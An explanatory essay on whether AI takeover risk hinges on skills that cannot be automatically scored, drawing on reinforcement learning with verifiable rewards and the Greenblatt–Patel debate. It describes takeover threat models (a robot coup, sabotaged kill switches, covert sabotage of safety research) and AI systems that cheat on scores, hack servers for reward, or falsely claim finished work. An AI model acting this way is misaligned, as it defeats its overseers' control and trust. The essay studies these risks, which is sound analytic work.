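# Does catastrophic AI risk depend on skill at tasks that cannot be checked?

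## What it means for a task to be checkable, and what the dispute is about

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have improved fastest at work that a computer can check, such as code, mathematics and parts of hacking. By most accounts, they have improved more slowly at work that is harder to check, such as business strategy or political judgement. Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk disagree about what this imbalance means. Some think AI systems would need the lagging skills to take control from people, so the danger depends on progress in those skills. Others think skill at code and engineering would be enough, or that the imbalance is itself dangerous.

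A task is checkable, or "verifiable" as many authors put it, if somebody can score the result quickly, cheaply and reliably, as with a sudoku. Tasks such as planning the merger of two companies are hard to check, or "fuzzy", because scoring the result is expensive, slow, dangerous or a matter of judgement. The difference matters because of how developers now train their models.

### Learning from an automatic check

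Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or piece of a word in a vast body of text, which pushes it towards reproducing what people write. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes a stage that developers have since added, beginning publicly with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024. In this stage, the model attempts problems a great many times, each time writing out a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. The training process makes similar reasoning more likely if the answer is correct and less likely if it is wrong.

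Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on producing practice problems automatically, describes one round of training. The training program picks a question, and the model generates several answers. A verifier, which may be a few lines of code, gives each answer a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is not. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the answers that scored 1 more probable. If a model solves an algebra problem in three of sixteen attempts, the update makes it slightly more likely to reason as it did in those three. If all sixteen fail, every score is 0 and the model learns almost nothing from the round.

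*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, gives the aim of the training as a formula. Simplified, and written as a quantity to maximise, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where *y* is the model's answer, *y\** is the known correct one, and the first term is the average score. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, drifts away from a fixed reference version, π<sub>ref</sub>; β sets how much the drift counts. The score depends only on whether the answer passes, whatever a person would have written, so human performance sets no ceiling on it. Toner makes the same point with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and went on improving well past the best human players.

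Developers have other sources of reward, but each has a drawback that automatic checks avoid. If people mark the attempts, the developer's budget limits how many the model gets, and difficult work needs markers who are scarce and expensive. A developer can instead train a second model to predict what human markers would prefer, but the model in training may find bad answers that the predictor scores highly. A developer can also use a language model as the judge. According to Toner, this method can mark almost anything, but there is no guarantee that the marks reflect what the developer cares about.

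According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, RLVR removes the problem of flawed learned judges and can fail in only one way, when a wrong solution passes the check. That exception is significant, because a programming exercise with three test cases will accept a program that only stores the three expected outputs. Checkability is therefore always a matter of degree, even in mathematics and code, which the guide lists as suitable subjects along with formal logic, factual questions and games.

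The method still spread quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a review of the year that RLVR had become the new major stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Wei's law and Karpathy's version

The best-known statement of what follows from all this comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

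- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the score tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions as better or worse, beyond a bare pass or fail.

The problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons meets all five criteria. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, checks them and refines them, has worked on this kind of problem. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

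Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This supports only half of the law. Wei notes that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular, so the record shows that AI has solved many checkable tasks but offers little evidence of how slowly it solves the others. Verifiability also has no unit of measurement, so "proportional" is best read as a rule of thumb.

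In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that traditional software automated whatever a programmer could specify, while neural networks automate whatever somebody can verify, because a network can practise such a task. Practice requires a fresh start after each attempt, a large number of attempts, and an automatic way of rewarding them. The fresh start adds to Wei's list, whose conditions all concern the check. A task can have an unmistakable result and still not allow practice. For example, an election has a clear winner, but a campaign manager cannot run it again with a different slogan.

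Karpathy thinks that when a model cannot practise a task, its skill must come from imitation, which he considers weaker, or from transfer, meaning improvement on tasks the model never trained on. He expects creative work, strategic work, and work that needs context and common sense to lag, and he calls the resulting mix of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach repeats an example from a later talk: models that excel at code and mathematics can give the wrong answer when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash fifty metres away.

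### The different ways of being hard to check

A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Toner's example is predicting whether a particular chemical reaction will yield a particular substance, which takes laboratory work to confirm. Other tasks are easy to check even though they have no single correct answer, such as writing a poem that fits a list of constraints.

Some tasks are hard to check only because checking them takes a lot of work. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, describes asking a model to find one number in a table buried in a PDF, where the table may be a poor-quality image. To be sure of the answer, someone has to open the file, find the table and read the number, which means redoing the whole task. Yang doubts that using a second model as a checker helps much, because if checking is almost as hard as solving, there is little reason to trust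 the checker more than the solver.

Other checks are slow. Wei mentions a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. Some tasks, like the election, allow only one attempt. In his debate with Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gives the examples of negotiating a trade deal and running a successful business. Neither fits easily into a container, a sealed software environment where a model can fail and start again.

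Some tasks are dangerous to test. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a new drug. Giving it to a patient is the most direct test, but if the drug fails, the patient dies. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. Griffin is concerned with alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers in that field can't release a hostile superhuman system to learn from the result.

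Experts may also disagree about what counts as good, as when two experienced managers differ over the merits of the same statement of company culture. Griffin points out that a firm could still judge the statement by its eventual effect on profit, though this would take a long time. Some work has no such effect to judge it by. *Can we safely automate alignment research* contrasts research that improves a numerical score, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual research, which other people check mainly by thinking about it. Sometimes the goal itself is unclear, as in the request "Make the kitchen nicer." *Benchmarking Real Work* separates such tasks from those that have a clear goal but are difficult to check.

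Finally, a result may be clear only to experts. A driver who is told the gearbox needs replacing usually has to take the mechanic's word for it. A reader commenting on Griffin's note gives the graver example of US Army officers who had to trust physicists' calculations about whether an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Dependence on experts is less of an obstacle to training, since a developer can hire them, but it is a serious one for a government or chief executive who must decide whether a system is safe.

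Wei notes that preparation can make a task checkable. A maths problem becomes trivial to mark once somebody has written the answer key, and a program becomes easy to check once somebody has written a good set of tests. A task can also look uncheckable merely because models are bad at it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research-reproduction task to twelve models spanning three years. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade.

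How far the boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks can move depends on what makes a task hard to check. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) distinguishes qualities that people can judge by inspecting the work, which are easy to check, from qualities that depend on facts about the world, which are hard to check. Better AI readers should make it easier to find out whether an article is clear, but they help much less in finding out whether a diet prolongs life. More money and better software can make a difficult check easier, but a task that is dangerous or can be attempted only once remains so even if marking the result takes no effort.

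### Which catastrophe, and which question

"AI catastrophe" also covers several outcomes. One is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research organisation Redwood Research, described a version to 80,000 Hours that he calls a "sudden robot coup". In this scenario, rival states build huge autonomous robot armies to keep up with each other, and the robots then seize power. He does not think this would require very superhuman abilities.

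Misuse is harm in which a person supplies the aim and the AI supplies skill. For example, a group that wants to shut down a country's power grid might use a model to break into the control systems. The group can provide the strategy and political judgement itself, so what an AI would need to act on its own does not determine how dangerous misuse is.

Catastrophe can also happen without any human or machine planning it. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments without intending to deceive. Developers who relied on these assessments might then accidentally release a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from their own. That system might attempt a takeover, so one kind of catastrophe can lead to another. Each kind could cause mass death or the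 collapse of essential systems, though a takeover need not kill anyone.

Even after we specify the kind of catastrophe, people often conflate three questions. Which skills does it require? Can developers train those skills directly by finding a usable check? If not, will AI systems acquire them anyway, by transfer from training on other things? Anyone who says that takeover risk will arise only once AI systems gain hard-to-check skills must hold that a takeover requires such skills, that developers cannot yet train them directly, and that transfer does not already supply them.

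The debate between Patel and Greenblatt shows how easily these questions can be confused. Patel doubted that a model trained in containers would become good at something like Texas politics. Greenblatt gave three replies. He expected fairly good transfer from training on a wide variety of tasks. He thought developers could get some direct feedback by letting a model work in real settings for a few days. He also said that skill at research and development would be enough to transform the world in any case. These replies answer different questions, so even if he is wrong about transfer, the other two could be right.

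It can be hard to tell from a finished product whether a skill came from direct training or transferred from training on other tasks. Toner's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner could not tell from outside the company whether OpenAI had found a way to check such tasks at scale, or whether earlier training on mathematics and code meant that the model needed only a little practice at browsing.

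Three positions divide the field:

- **Takeover waits on hard-to-check skill.** An AI takeover would need strategy, politics and judgement in unfamiliar situations, so the risk stays limited until AI systems acquire them. The nearest published argument is Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, who holds that AI systems cannot become good at most things without practice in the real world, though his subject is superintelligence and he does not discuss takeover as such.
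- **Checkable skill is enough.** AI systems that are very good at measurable work such as engineering, AI research or hacking could bring about a catastrophe even if they remained poor at politics, which is close to Greenblatt's view.
- **The gap is itself the danger.** AI systems that are far better at producing powerful results than anyone, human or machine, is at judging them could lead people into disaster by way of errors that nobody catches, as Bowkis and colleagues fear for alignment research.

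## The argument that takeover needs skills nobody can score

No AI system has ever taken control from people, so any account of the skills it would need rests on imagined scenarios. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential account in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "cognitive superpowers": hacking, technology research, economic productivity, intelligence amplification (the ability to improve AI systems), social manipulation, and strategizing (planning to reach distant goals). The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, point out that hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers. They see strategizing as the work of leaders.

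A developer could train part of each superpower with a score, but not all of it, so sorting the superpowers by whether they can be trained this way gives a less tidy division.

| Superpower | What a developer could score | What would be hard to score |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Whether an attack works on a copy of the target system | Whether the people defending the real system notice |
| Technology research | Whether a design works in simulation or a quick laboratory test | Whether a new weapon works in a war |
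| Economic productivity | Whether a program runs or a set of accounts balances | Whether a firm will prosper for ten years |
| Intelligence amplification | Whether a change makes a small model learn faster | Whether the change pays off in the largest training runs, which cost too much to repeat often |
| Social manipulation | Whether one person changes an answer after one conversation | Whether a minister stays loyal through a crisis |
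| Strategizing | Whether a plan wins a simulated game | Whether a plan wins against real rivals |

Barak and Edelman mention some tasks that a takeover might require: setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries, and building laboratories in secret. These tasks also combine parts that an AI system could practise repeatedly with parts that it could not. It could practise designing a laboratory in software as often as its developer liked, but not hiding one from a real intelligence service, because the first failure would start an investigation.

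The argument that takeover must wait for skill at hard-to-check tasks has three premises: AI systems become good at a task by practising it with feedback, any takeover includes some steps that they cannot practise, and practice at other tasks gives them little skill at those steps. If all three are true, an AI system could write better software than any person and still fail to keep a general on its side. An unpractised system might get lucky, as an unpractised politician sometimes does, but a plan that needs luck several times in a row will usually fail.

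### Why long plans are hard to learn

Barak and Edelman base their case on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. They classify the goals of engineers and artists as short-term because other people can judge a finished product on its merits. This includes building a bridge that has to stand for decades, since engineers can test its stability before construction. The leader of a company or country has long-term goals, and nobody can assess the leader's strategy with confidence until it has been carried out.

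This causes a problem for reinforcement learning. Suppose a system receives a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability ε of leading to a dead end. The share of attempts that ever reach the reward is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

which shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. If ε is 5%, about 36% of attempts survive twenty steps and about 0.6% survive a hundred. Only about one in 28,500 survives two hundred. At that length almost every round would consist of failures alone, and training would nearly stop.

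Barak and Edelman think AlphaZero avoided the problem because chess and Go have few legal moves and the program could return to any position and try something else. Karpathy considers a fresh start necessary for practice, and real negotiations do not allow one.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the reward comes only at the end. If a developer can score progress every ten steps, about 60% of attempts reach the next scored step, and the system can learn from them. The obstacle is therefore most serious for plans that show no measurable progress until late, or that look like failures until they succeed.

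In 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, Barak and Edelman expected powerful systems to come from training on short objectives such as predicting the next word. The spread of RLVR shows that they underestimated reinforcement learning. But developers have mostly applied it to tasks that a model can restart, so the point about fresh starts has held up better.

### Whether superhuman strategy would be worth much

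Barak and Edelman also doubt that an AI system would gain much from planning over years, even if somebody built one that could. They compare such planning to weather forecasting. Over a few days, a large computer model forecasts far better than a simple rule of thumb, but its advantage fades as the forecast reaches further ahead, because small uncertainties grow. They expect the same in business and politics, since both involve long periods and many unpredictable people.

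They therefore think the usual picture of humans against AI is wrong, because people will have AI tools too. They ask the reader to imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. If extra cleverness helps less as plans get longer, the AI chief executive adds little, and most of both firms' power comes from their engineers.

Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is weak. They use Swedish men's cognitive scores from army entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and mayors about 0.6, while doctors scored about 1.2. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they say, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. But boards and voters also choose leaders for their connections,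 ambition and charm, so leaders' scores are poor evidence of how much cleverness would help them do the job. In the same data, scores also rise with firm size, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average for the heads of the smallest firms to 0.85 for the heads of the largest. We also can't infer much from human scores about a system far outside their range.

The weather comparison is also limited because a strategist, unlike a forecaster, can act to make the future more predictable, for instance by buying a rival company. A strategist can also revise a plan every day. Some strategies hardly depend on prediction. Money and computing power are useful in most futures, so an AI system could accumulate them without predicting which one will occur.

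If elaborate long-term plans add little, then an AI system seeking control would not need them either. It could advance through a series of short-term successes, many of them at tasks that developers can train AI to do. Barak and Edelman answer that people with AI tools of their own could match such a system at each stage, but this requires the tools to be as good as the hostile system and to stay loyal. They say that a system with only short-term goals cannot want to take over the world, though they concede in a footnote that training in short episodes might accidentally produce a system with long-term goals. The disagreement is then about whether people can trust the AI systems that do their engineering, rather than about strategic skill.

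### Why the missing practice may be hard to supply

Reed makes the most developed case that skill needs practice. His target is the idea that a company could automate AI research inside a data centre and soon afterwards have AI systems that are superhuman at everything. He argues in five steps:

1. AI systems can't become good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
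3. Teaching models to learn more from each example would not solve this, because for most tasks the relevant data does not exist.
4. Simulations and artificial data would not solve it either.
5. The data will therefore become available only as companies put AI systems to work throughout the economy.

The internet contains a great deal of writing about negotiation, but very few move-by-move records of people negotiating. Programming is different because the text is the work itself, and programmers have left vast amounts of it on sites such as GitHub. Reed compares training a language model for most other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He says Anthropic's model Claude can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but does not play it very well.

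The example supports the idea that practice matters, but it does not show that practice is impossible to arrange. A computer can run as many games of Dominion as anyone wants, so a developer who cared about the game could presumably train a strong player. Reed's argument therefore depends mainly on his fourth step, the claim that simulations are inadequate.

The first of his two reasons is that AI researchers shut inside a data centre could not tell whether they were making progress. They might design a test of political skill and raise their successor's score on it, but they could not check whether the score reflected an ability to win over voters. Reed cites SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software problems, as a warning. He reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. This is an example of Goodhart's law,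 the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target, and the essay takes its title from it.

His other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A simulator could not contain information about what people will buy and at what price, however intelligent its designer, because that information does not exist until people create it by buying things. Reed illustrates this with his experience of playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing strategies alone, and finds that they have almost no predictive value by about the fifth minute. He jokes that an AI system that escaped from a data centre after a year of improving itself would find the same.

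Both reasons count against a simulation that predicts the real world, but a simulation may not need to do that to provide useful practice. Pilots train in simulators that do not predict any actual flight. They learn how to respond to trouble, and they can use that skill in weather that nobody programmed. If AI systems can learn in the same way, they might learn a good deal from a simulated election that does not forecast how any real voter will behave. The value of that practice would then depend on how well the skill transfers to real elections.

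Reed thinks skills learned in training transfer poorly to other tasks. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. He says that, by the company's account, each environment takes one engineer about a week and fixes a single weakness observed in a leading model. He argues that companies would not need to fix weaknesses one at a time if skills spread easily between tasks. Greenblatt, by contrast, told Dwarkesh Patel he would bet that typical training environments look very different from the tasks people later give the models, and that transfer makes up for much of the difference. Reed admits that he may be underestimating how well this training generalises.

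A related hope is that AI systems will learn on the job. Greenblatt suggests training them across a huge number of environments where they have to figure out an unfamiliar situation with limited resources. A system trained this way might arrive at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, with no special knowledge of its processes and quickly become a good engineer. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learning method in isolation, because they would need a varied set of real problems to compare methods on.

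Patel compared AI to a brilliant new graduate who, he thinks, would not know what to do if put in charge of negotiations with Iran. Greenblatt replied that somebody who picks up new fields quickly would do fairly well after some time to practise and talk to people, because most fields are "fundamentally pretty shallow". He gave software as an example, and estimated that an AI system can learn as much about a large body of code in an hour as a person might in a few weeks, though not as much as a person who has worked on it for two years. This estimate is informal, and AI developers can check and train code reading directly, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a system could learn Iranian politics as fast.

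Patel also worries that a developer might not know whether transfer had occurred. He says OpenAI had to try its GPT-4.5 model in practice to learn that it was disappointing. Testing whether a model had become good at running a business or a legislature would take much longer, and an automated research team could not do it inside its own computers.

If Reed is right, the risk of takeover is delayed. He does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he expects companies to gather the missing data by putting AI systems to work. Organisations would not have AI systems practise a takeover, but many would use them to negotiate contracts, lobby officials and manage staff. As AI systems did more of this work, fewer steps of a takeover would be wholly unfamiliar to them.

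### How much a few unrepeatable steps matter

A simple calculation shows why the argument puts so much weight on steps that allow only one try. Suppose a plan has *k* steps that an AI system can attempt up to *n* times each, with a probability *p* of success on each try. It also has *m* steps that allow a single attempt, with a probability *q* of success. If every attempt is independent of the others, the probability that the whole plan succeeds is

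$$\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]^k \times q^m$$

Suppose a plan has twenty steps, and a system can try each one up to ten times with a 50% chance of success per try. The chance of failing all ten tries at a given step is 1 in 1,024, so even this mediocre system has about a 98% chance of completing all twenty steps. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly retries raise the chance of success.

| The plan | Chance of success |
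|---|---|
| Twenty repeatable steps and nothing else | 98% |
| The same, plus two single-attempt steps at 50% each | 25% |
| The same, plus five single-attempt steps at 50% each | 3% |
| The same, plus five single-attempt steps at 90% each | 58% |
| Twenty repeatable steps, where each failed try has a 5% chance of exposing the plan | 37% |
| The same risk of exposure, plus five single-attempt steps at 90% each | 22% |

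To have an even chance of completing five single-attempt steps with no risk of exposure, the system would need to succeed at each about 87% of the time. In this sense, takeover might not be feasible until AI systems gain skills that are hard to check. Better hacking would barely improve a plan whose repeatable steps already succeed 98% of the time, while better judgement in the remaining steps could raise its chance of success nearly twentyfold.

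A takeover plan is secret, and a failed attempt at any step could expose it. A model that fails to break into a practice system in a container can simply try again, but if it fails against a real power company, somebody may read the logs and discover the attempt. An AI system would therefore need to be highly reliable even at the parts of its plan that can be checked and are easy to repeat in training.

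However, assuming that the steps are independent may understate the plan's chance of success, because several of the difficult steps might depend on the same skill, such as judging what other people will do. Suppose there is an even chance that a system has this skill. If it does, it succeeds at each of the five steps 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, it succeeds only 10% of the time. Its average success rate at each step is still 50%, but the whole plan succeeds about 30% of the time, rather than the 3% that observers would calculate from that average if they assumed independence.

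The number of takeover attempts matters too. If twenty AI systems independently tried plans that each had a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 46%. This pessimistically assumes that people learn nothing from earlier failures. But a plan's low chance of success is reassuring only if failed attempts are rare, survivable and followed by a competent response.

The calculation also doesn't determine the number of single-attempt steps, which depends on the route to takeover. Greenblatt thinks skill at research and development would be enough to transform the world, which implies that some routes have very few such steps.

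### Scoring the outcome instead of the plan

Critics of the claim that nobody can score strategy can reply that a developer does not have to judge whether a strategy is wise if it is possible to wait and see whether it works. The developer could score a business strategy by the company's profits and a campaign strategy by the candidate's vote total, and would not need an expert to interpret either number.

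For example, a developer could in principle train business strategy directly by giving a thousand copies of a model $10,000 each to start a small business. After six months, auditors would check the accounts for fraud, and the training process would reinforce whatever the most profitable copies had done. The starting capital would total $10 million, which a large AI company could afford.

This exercise would be slow, allowing only two rounds a year, whereas a coding exercise may take minutes. The thousand copies would also be trading in the same economy at the same time, so they might learn habits that suited a boom and failed in the recession that followed. It would also be hard to tell which decisions deserved credit, because a business that prospers after six months has made thousands of them, some bad. Barak and Edelman's objection about long tasks applies fully here unless the developer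 can find useful signs of progress along the way, such as sales in the first week.

People cope with the same difficulty, and some critics take this as evidence that AI systems could too. Nobody had landed on the Moon before 1969, so the Apollo astronauts and engineers could not have learned from repeated feedback on Moon landings. They relied on general ability and skills from other work, and they rehearsed as much of the task as they could. Two months before the first landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew nearly the whole mission, stopping short of the surface. The example shows that an organisation can succeed at something new when most of the parts are familiar. An AI system planning a takeover would have fewer chances to rehearse in the open, and people would be trying to stop it.

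Greenblatt describes a less ambitious way to get practice from the real world, which he thinks companies may already use in some form. When a model does a job badly for an engineer at an AI company, the company can turn that job into a training exercise, with a marking scheme based on what the engineer wanted. Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of an AI video editor on a month-long trial, whose final episode is approved and becomes part of its training. Methods like these would steadily reduce the range of work that AI systems have never practised.

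Outcome scores would also change the goals that AI systems learn. Scoring by results rewards whatever produced them, including undetected deception. Greenblatt expects that companies would punish the cheating they discovered and reinforce the cheating they missed, and that some systems might come to pursue longer-term strategies as a result. So if outcome scores do make strategy trainable, they weaken the argument that AI systems will lack the skill for takeover, and they also give people less reason to trust how the systems will use that skill.

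Outcome scores help least with the steps most important to the argument, such as subverting an army, because no developer will run repeated trials of them. An AI system's skill at these steps would have to come from related tasks, so the case for relying on outcomes depends on whether skill at those tasks transfers.

### Whether sloppy systems would botch a takeover

Anyone who has used AI systems for demanding work has some reason to doubt that these systems could run a conspiracy. They sometimes claim to have finished a task when they haven't, or do it badly without mentioning the flaws. The same habits would seem to hurt a takeover plan. A system that wanted to equip a robot army would have to choose suppliers, detect fraud and make sure the machines worked in bad weather, and it would fail if it only appeared to have done these things well.

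Whether this is reassuring depends on why the work is sloppy. Dwarkesh Patel leans towards thinking that the models lack the ability. He compares them to a teenager who pretends to know how to do a job that is too hard, and he expects the problem to shrink as the models improve. Greenblatt told Patel that he attributes the problem to misalignment. He argued that a model trying to help would admit it was struggling, even if it could not do the task. He sees the worst behaviour when he pushes models hard on tasks at the limit of their ability, including when he has clearly told them not to cheat.

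That pattern fits both explanations, because a system starts to fail at tasks near the limit of its ability and also gains the most from cheating on them. But the explanations lead to different predictions about takeover. If a system does careless work because its score does not depend on care, it might be much more careful when pursuing an aim of its own. People who had judged its abilities by the work it did for them would then have underestimated it.

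Motive can explain only part of the gap, though. If training rewarded an AI system for years for writing reports that looked sound, the system may never have practised writing reports that were sound, and a new aim would not give it that skill. Greenblatt's explanation is most worrying for tasks that a system has done well under strict checking. It gives less reason to expect hidden skill at tasks that nobody has ever been able to check.

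Patel accepted that cheating by AI systems could become extremely destructive, but he ended the debate still doubtful that takeover was very likely, for reasons that had little to do with strategic skill. He did not see why huge numbers of AI systems, including those built by different companies, would join the same conspiracy. He also expected smaller disasters to come first, such as an AI system killing a thousand people to raise quarterly profits, and thought that society would then insist on a solution before going further. Greenblatt, who puts the chance of a takeover by 2040 at around 35 to 40%, replied that the United States and China might recognise the problem and carry on anyway because each feared losing the race.

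## The argument that skill at checkable tasks is enough

An AI system that is too poor at hard-to-check tasks to win an election might still cause a catastrophe. It might build better weapons than anyone else can, or a person with bad intentions might supply the judgement it lacks. It might also run as so many copies that ordinary ability would be enough. The AI would have to do much more hard-to-check work in some of these cases than in others.

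### Technology in place of politics

In his August 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt listed the work he thinks would be enough to transform the world: designing chips, building the factories that make them, running other factories, designing and operating robots, and AI research, including building AI systems for new fields from whatever data exists. AI systems that were extremely good at all this could set off what he calls an industrial explosion, in which they build far more computing power and use it to run far more AI. He thinks this would be dangerous even if the AI systems were poor at politics, because people might not understand what was happening in the new economy.

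Patel restated the idea using the example of someone who wanted to transform the eighteenth century. That person could learn to get things done in Westminster, but would have little need to persuade the king of anything if they could immediately start building steamships, telegraphs and Maxim guns, the first fully automatic machine guns. Greenblatt agreed that this was basically his view.

The argument has some historical support. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim guns, artillery and gunboats killed around 10,000 of its opponents and lost about fifty men. But a state had already paid for those guns and shipped them up the Nile. Patel's comparison also assumes that somebody can get the ships built. James Watt knew how to build his improved steam engine, which he patented in 1769, but he still needed a rich partner, an ironmaster who could bore accurate cylinders,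 and an Act of Parliament that extended his patent.

The comparison therefore makes it plausible that finished machines can replace political skill, but it doesn't explain how an AI system without that skill would get them built. Greenblatt argues that companies will pay for robots that do useful work and governments will pay for weapons, so an AI system would not have to persuade anyone to build them.

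### Waiting for the physical world

Hardware research is checkable in the sense that a chip either works or doesn't, but it fails Wei's condition that a check should take seconds. However fast an AI system thinks, it has to wait months for a silicon wafer to pass through an advanced chip factory, and years for a new factory to be built.

Suppose that waiting takes up a share *w* of a project, and that AI systems do all the other work *k* times faster than people. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

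$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/k}$$

If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster but half the original time was spent waiting, the project goes about twice as fast. If a fifth was spent waiting, it goes nearly five times as fast, and if a twentieth was, about seventeen times. An industrial explosion therefore depends heavily on how much of the time is spent waiting, which probably varies from one technology to another.

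AI systems could reduce the waiting. They could run many trials at once, or use simulations to rule out bad designs before anyone builds them. They could also improve the software of existing machines, which is probably the quickest option. Patel pointed out that robots already work fairly well when a person steers them remotely, which suggests that they mainly lack a model to steer them. A developer can train much of that skill in simulation, restarting after each attempt.

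Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that people disagree a lot about how much intellectual work helps with a takeover, and that he had not fully analysed how long it would take to build large numbers of robots.

A slow build-up would also give the AI systems time to get some of the practice at politics that Reed thinks they lack. So by the time there were enough robots to matter, it might make little difference whether a takeover could succeed without political skill.

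### How a robot coup would work

In Greenblatt's "sudden robot coup", the United States and China each choose to build a robot army to match the other's, so no AI system has to win over a general or a legislature.

Both countries would presumably want a way to turn their robots off, but Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that this is tricky. The switch has to respond to a remote signal that clever machines cannot block, and it has to withstand their tampering. AI systems that had helped design the robots could have sabotaged the switch beforehand. They could also use cyberattacks to disrupt the human response, so they might succeed even while the robot army still looked weaker than the human one.

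This scenario removes most of the single-attempt steps that make a takeover so difficult, but the AI systems still have to hide their intentions, judge when they are strong enough, and act together. They would get some relevant practice from military exercises, which have a winner. They would get much less practice at deceiving their owners for years, unless training had rewarded deception that nobody noticed.

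Greenblatt described to Dwarkesh Patel how score-seeking systems might come to attempt a takeover. If a company asks a model to design the next great iPhone, the model might find it easier to break into the developer's servers and give itself a high score. Patel asked why the model wouldn't stop there. Greenblatt replied that if this kept happening, developers would strengthen their servers and train models not to attack them. That might produce models that plan further ahead, or models that care about some broader goal and are still willing to cheat for it. And if taking over became easy enough, a model might do it just because control would be useful for almost any goal.

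In his account, the systems do not need to agree on a plan in advance. One begins, and the others judge that it is a good moment to join. Developers might assign another AI system to report conspiracies, but its warning would help little if people could not understand the evidence, or if it came after the robots had started moving.

Several parts of this scenario are open to doubt. Governments would have to hand over most of their military strength to machines and keep too little in human hands to resist. Systems from rival countries and companies would have to see the same moment as an opportunity. Greenblatt himself thinks a quieter scenario may be the most plausible, in which the AI systems do excellent work, cure diseases and build up industry while secretly sabotaging the research that would expose them. They make no aggressive move until people can't resist, and perhaps not even then.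 They would need less military skill than in the robot coup, but would have to keep up the deception far longer.

### When a person supplies the aim

Misuse requires much less of an AI system. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill very large numbers of people. In the early 1990s it tried to attack with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but it is not known to have killed anybody with either. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. The cult had the aim and the organisation but lacked technical competence.

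Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave a similar example in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He worried that a model could help "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh" make a much more destructive weapon. McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 with a truck bomb, chose the target and the date himself. An AI system that helped someone like him would not need to be good at choosing either.

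If an attack needs an aim, money, patience and a rare technical skill, a model that supplies the skill can make the attack possible even if it is useless at everything else. The argument is strongest where many people already have the aim, money and patience. It is weaker where the technical work requires judgement. For example, the cult Aum Shinrikyo seems to have grown a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, and a model that answered the cult's questions correctly might still not have noticed that the project was going wrong.

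### The skills that trigger safeguards

AI companies have based much of their safety policy on this kind of reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original policy as a series of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of dangerous ability. A company making such a commitment has to name the abilities that would trigger it.

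OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose these areas with "severe harm" in mind, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

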